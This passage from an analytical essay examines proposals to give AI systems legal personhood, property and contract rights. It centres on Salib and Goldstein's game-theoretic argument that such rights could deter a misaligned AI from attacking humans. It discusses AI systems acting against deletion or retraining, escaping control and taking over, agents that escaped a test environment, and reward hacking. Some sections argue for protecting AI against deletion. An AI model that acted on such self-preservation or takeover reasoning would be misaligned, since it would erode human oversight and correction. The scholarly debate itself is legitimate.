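Hernandez Delgado's examples suggest that the pressure might stop at a few practical rights. Spanish funds and British unit trusts do have some rights, since they have separate assets and can take part in lawsuits. But they have existed for decades without gaining anything like the rights of a human being. AI agents may be different because they can ask for more rights and because people may sympathise with them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also expects agents to use contracts and courts for their own dealings, which would give businesses that trade with them a reason to want clearer rules.

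An agent with goals of its own might also need a reason to comply. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by law professor Gabriel Weil in which trusted humans would make contracts on an agent's behalf. If the agent did the work, the client would owe the agreed benefit to these intermediaries, who would have promised to pass it on in whatever form the agent requested. The agent would have no right to enforce that promise, so the incentive would depend on the intermediaries' reputation. Some workshop participants would go further and give agents secure property rights, so that even agents that developers had failed to align with the law would benefit from trading peacefully with humans.

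## Property, contract and liability for AI systems themselves

A court cannot usefully fine an AI agent that owns nothing. If the agent owned money and needed it, a court could threaten to take some away. This is the basic argument for giving AI systems rights to control them, and it contradicts Hoel's view that every right people give AI reduces their control over it.

In February 2017, the European Parliament took up the idea in a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution described robots that learn from experience, choose their own trading partners and negotiate terms. Parliament argued that when such a robot causes harm, the traditional rules may not identify anyone who has to pay. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament's summary, *Civil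 law rules on robotics*, also mentions a compensation fund for damage that insurance did not cover. The resolution did not change the law, and it acknowledged that makers and owners could be strictly liable, in which case somebody would have to pay even without a new kind of legal person.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, replied that electronic persons could become liability shields. They accept that a legislature could create such persons, since companies show that a legal person doesn't need a mind. But they object that the legal duties of electronic persons may mean little in practice. Some past legal persons were accountable but had no funds, and others had plenty of funds but were not accountable to anyone. If the furniture maker had registered its purchasing agent as an electronic person with $5,000, it could tell the timber supplier to sue the agent,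 which would have only that $5,000 to lose.

Salib and Goldstein draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem. They argue that if AI systems are hard to deter because they have nothing to lose, the law should let them have something to lose.

### Why each side attacks under present law

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Such a system would have goals that conflict with people's, and it could predict what people would do and plan around it. It would also be moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control but no certainty of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein put GPT-4 below this level because people could turn it off instantly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of a test environment, but that is still far from holding out against everyone who might want to shut them down.

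Suppose the system's goals overlap 40% with its owner's, and the owner would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. Because the system is property, the owner may delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would side with the owner. The system cannot achieve its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to act before the owner does. The owner benefits from the replacement, but other people share the risk that the old system fights back.

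Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, humans and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans':

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

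If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects substantial assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used. Attacks destroy resources, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

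Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion if humans get their way.

### Rights that would not bring peace

One obvious solution is to protect AI systems against deletion and forced retraining. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans can still make the AI work for them full time, but they face a penalty for violating its basic protections. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, it now gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither gains by switching.

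This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, so together they need more than 4,000. In the first table, a one-sided attack leaves 5,000 to divide. If the attack left only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, and they would go back to attacking each other.

The promise is also hard to believe. Whatever the AI gains from these protections comes at humans' expense, so humans always have a reason to withdraw them. That reason gets stronger if they expect the AI to become more powerful, because they may prefer to fight while they can still win.

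Salib and Goldstein think some other rights would make people less safe. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly become too strong to need peace. An AI with a right to reproduce could make enough copies of itself to outnumber humans. A right to privacy would make it harder for humans to estimate an AI's strength, and wars often start when each side misjudges the other.

They take no firm position on political rights. An AI without a vote might fear that a government would tax away everything it earned. But American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end trade that benefits both sides.

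### How contracts change the payoffs

Contracts can make both sides better off. An AI that needs computing power for its own goal might offer to design a vaccine in exchange. Under present law, neither side could rely on the deal, because the AI cannot make an enforceable contract and its owner could confiscate the computing power.

Salib and Goldstein model a single deal like this, again with the AI's payoff first:

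| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| The AI keeps it and humans don't | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Humans keep it and the AI doesn't | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Neither keeps it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court, each side does better by cheating, so the deal never happens. A court makes whoever cheats pay damages and legal costs, so both sides do best by keeping their word.

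The two sides could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other. If one broke it and won, there might be no court left, or nobody left to sue. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, however. Each such deal brings only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack ends the game and trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. The choice between attacking now and continuing to trade then looks like this:

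| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Once AI systems have these rights, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but to attack if it expects an attack. Peace still depends on each side expecting the other to choose it, so Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while humans could still force AI systems to work for nothing. Humans would then be giving up something valuable to show that they intended to trade.

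Contract rights need support from other rights. Without property rights, anyone could take the computing power an AI had earned. Without a right to sue for harm, humans could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein cite early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they could not recover a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons.

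There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But European countries traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war. The evidence also comes from groups with similar abilities, and the abilities of humans and AI systems may not be similar.

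### How much future trade peace requires

In the model, an attacker gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker could probably keep some of its earlier earnings and take the 5,000 as well. Only future trade would then discourage an attack, so both sides would always need to expect at least 1,667 more deals. If they expected trade to end, perhaps because humans would soon have nothing left to sell, attacking would become attractive long before the last deal.

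Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just require more deals. With their numbers, even a small discount can defeat the argument. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the value of an endless series is:

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

This never reaches 5,000, however long trade lasts. To reach it, the discount has to be below 0.06% per deal. For an AI that made one deal a day, that is a generous limit of about 20% a year. For one that made a deal each week, the limit is only about 3% a year. A small risk that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, so the AI would also have to be fairly confident that nobody was about to delete it.

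These calculations show that rights alone don't guarantee peace. The AI would also have to trade a lot and expect to exist for a long time. The calculations don't refute the general argument, since larger or more frequent deals would make peace easier.

### Whether AI systems have stable goals

Future deals matter to an AI only if it will still have the same goal when they happen. Salib and Goldstein give several examples of training that produced goals nobody intended. In a boat-racing video game, one AI learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Another learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them in a world with no monsters.

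These examples show that an AI can learn the wrong goal, but not that a modern agent keeps the same goal from one task to the next. In the toner experiments described earlier, slightly changing the instruction or adding a deadline changed whether a model obeyed the law. The furniture maker's purchasing agent, whose goal is to get oak by Friday, gains nothing from trade next year.

An AI without lasting goals is also less likely to plan a takeover, so the model's failure to cover such AIs may not matter much for catastrophic risk. It matters more for ordinary harm, because the purchasing agent can cause a $2 million loss without any long-term plan, and property rights would give it little reason to avoid that loss.

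The model also treats all AI systems as one player and all humans as another. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI of this kind may act as one player, since its copies could share a goal and coordinate. If there were several systems with different goals, a system that preferred peace would still face the risk that another's attack would turn humans against all of them.

### Trading with a far more capable AI

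The argument also requires humans to have something worth buying. For a while, humans may be better than AI systems at some tasks, such as delicate work with their hands. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to disappear eventually, but they think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a job.

In their example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 in fees by doing her taxes, so she hires Betty. Likewise, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because its computing power is more valuable for finding primes.

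This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of advanced computer chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage shows that Alice gains by hiring Betty, but it doesn't show that she gains more than she would by taking Betty's house. Suppose an AI earns $200 a day from a worker's help, after paying wages, and could earn $500 a day by using the land and energy that support the worker. It would gain more by taking them, unless doing so was too expensive or risky. The model also fixes the reward for an attack at 5,000 while letting the gains from trade grow forever, even though an AI that had seized the world's factories could keep producing with them.

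Even if peace benefits both sides, humans might get poor terms. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win the rest. Each side could then expect 40% of the total from fighting, and would accept any settlement that gave it more. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from fighting and humans could expect 8%. A settlement would still be better for both, but humans might have to accept little more than 8%.

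### Who enforces the bargain

Human courts would enforce these contracts. An AI would therefore have to expect judges to rule for it against people, and officials to collect what it was owed. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges and officials usually follow written law, so changing the law could change the outcome.

But another part of their argument makes the promise less believable. They see little danger in granting rights too early, because humans would probably unite to override those rights if an AI tried to seize power or caused immense harm. That may reassure humans, but an AI that expected to lose its rights because of another system's crime would have less reason to remain peaceful.

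At the other extreme, an AI might become powerful enough to ignore the courts, which is a version of the fear that property would let AI systems acquire wider power. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve itself without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to log how it used computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the AI become uncontrollable, even if nobody had been harmed yet. They also suggest that humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were losing a conflict, since this would probably hurt the AI more than the humans.

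They conclude that private-law rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion depends on their premise that conflict is almost certain without those rights. If developers can build AI systems whose goals fit well with people's, or can keep control of the others, the rights would give money and legal protection to systems that were already safe. AI companies would also have less reason to build systems they could not own or retrain.

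### Fitting personhood to the problem

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* starts from a more limited problem. An agent that finds its own funding and pays for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies and harm someone years later. To make the agent liable, the paper proposes giving it a stable identity, so that a claimant could find and name it. A court could then seize its money or "arrest" its software.

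The paper's idea of personhood as an adjustable bundle comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on property. Ostrom found that communities often split ownership into separate rights, so that a person might be allowed to use land but not sell it. An AI agent could similarly be liable for damages without being able to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

Seizing the agent's money compensates the victim even if the threat of seizure does not deter the agent. The proposal therefore depends less on theories about AI goals than Salib and Goldstein's does. But the agent may have spent all its money on servers, and arresting one copy of the software leaves any other copies running.

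A different AI system might need protection instead of liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines a family that spends decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Her descendants might feel a duty to look after it, as local Māori do towards the Whanganui River. They would care more about a rule against deleting it than about whether it could open a bank account.

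Company law could already provide some of this flexibility. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that an AI system run an operating company with a limited purpose, while a human-controlled holding company keeps ultimate liability. Brensing is developing a pilot with European limited companies. Baeyaert similarly favours limited legal recognition for AI in particular contexts, with humans remaining ultimately liable.

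If the holding company has enough money, this arrangement protects victims better than electronic personhood would. But it offers an AI less security than Salib and Goldstein want, because the humans in charge can reverse it. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, think a liable AI agent would need assets under its own control that a court could seize. An operating company would meet this condition only as long as its parent left the money in the company.

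### A company-like person or a legal identity

Alexander and colleagues see a danger in treating all legal personhood as one adjustable bundle. They contrast the fictional personhood of companies with what international law calls legal identity. A human being's legal identity normally begins when the state registers the birth and records details such as name, sex, and date and place of birth. In most countries it automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life, freedom from slavery and freedom of speech.

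The contract, property and tort rights that Salib and Goldstein propose resemble a company's. But their argument depends on the AI expecting these rights to last, and a legislature can abolish a kind of company it created. Legal identity would give the AI firmer protection, but it would also bring rights that Salib and Goldstein consider unnecessary or dangerous, possibly including privacy. So their proposal would probably need a new status, with company-like rights that are unusually hard to withdraw.

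Alexander and colleagues warn that treating every future AI system as an object could also make the law incoherent. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and nobody can do these things with an object. Countries might also handle such cases in conflicting ways. A company-like entity could receive an inheritance for a robot's upkeep, so leaving money to a robot doesn't require giving it legal identity. Marriage would be harder to accommodate, because companies cannot marry.

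### What an AI would need before damages could deter it

A right to own property would not by itself make an AI agent afraid of being sued, or act as if it were. Several other things would have to be true:

- It has assets that its owner cannot simply withdraw and that it cannot easily hide with another copy.
- Losing those assets would make it harder for the agent to achieve its goal.
- Victims can identify the agent and win often enough for the risk to matter.
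- Its goal lasts longer than a lawsuit.

Luna fails at the first step, because Andon Labs controls its money and would bear the cost of any award. The A-corp has a similar weakness, since its human owners can take out the profits.

Suppose instead that the purchasing agent owns $100,000 of prepaid computing time, which it needs for future orders. Breaking into the supplier's system would be worth $15,000 to it, and there is a 20% chance that a court would then take everything it owns. Its expected loss is $20,000, so the break-in is not worthwhile. But if it can first move $60,000 of computing time to a copy with the same goal, the expected loss falls to $8,000 and the break-in becomes worthwhile.

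Even if the threat usually worked, when it failed the supplier could collect at most $100,000 of its $2 million loss. Making the agent liable would not justify releasing the furniture maker or the AI company from liability, because the supplier would then have only a judgment-proof defendant to sue.

### Arguments from the welfare of AI systems

All these arguments would apply to an AI system that felt nothing. Welfare arguments depend instead on whether things can go well or badly for the system. Brensing separates this question of moral status from legal personhood. Companies are legal persons without moral status, and animals may have moral status without being legal persons.

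The welfare and safety arguments for AI rights can favour different systems. A weak AI that could suffer would have a strong welfare claim but would pose little threat, so the safety argument would give people no reason to grant it rights. A powerful AI with no feelings would have no welfare claim, but the safety argument would still apply.

Salib and Goldstein think even people who care mainly about AI welfare should consider giving AIs private-law rights. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have competing theories of how consciousness arises. People also have a poor record of granting rights that require them to give something up, as factory farming shows. An AI with private-law rights could pursue whatever is good for it without humans having to work out what that is.

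This is a good argument only for AI systems that can bargain well. Salib and Goldstein point out that contract rights can harm those who make foolish deals, which is why most American states do not enforce most contracts against children. An AI that could suffer but not look after its own interests would need direct protection. The safety argument also gives people no reason to keep an AI's rights once those rights stop making humans safer. Salib and Goldstein think overriding rights granted for safety would be less morally serious than overriding a human's rights, but that may not be true if the AI can suffer.
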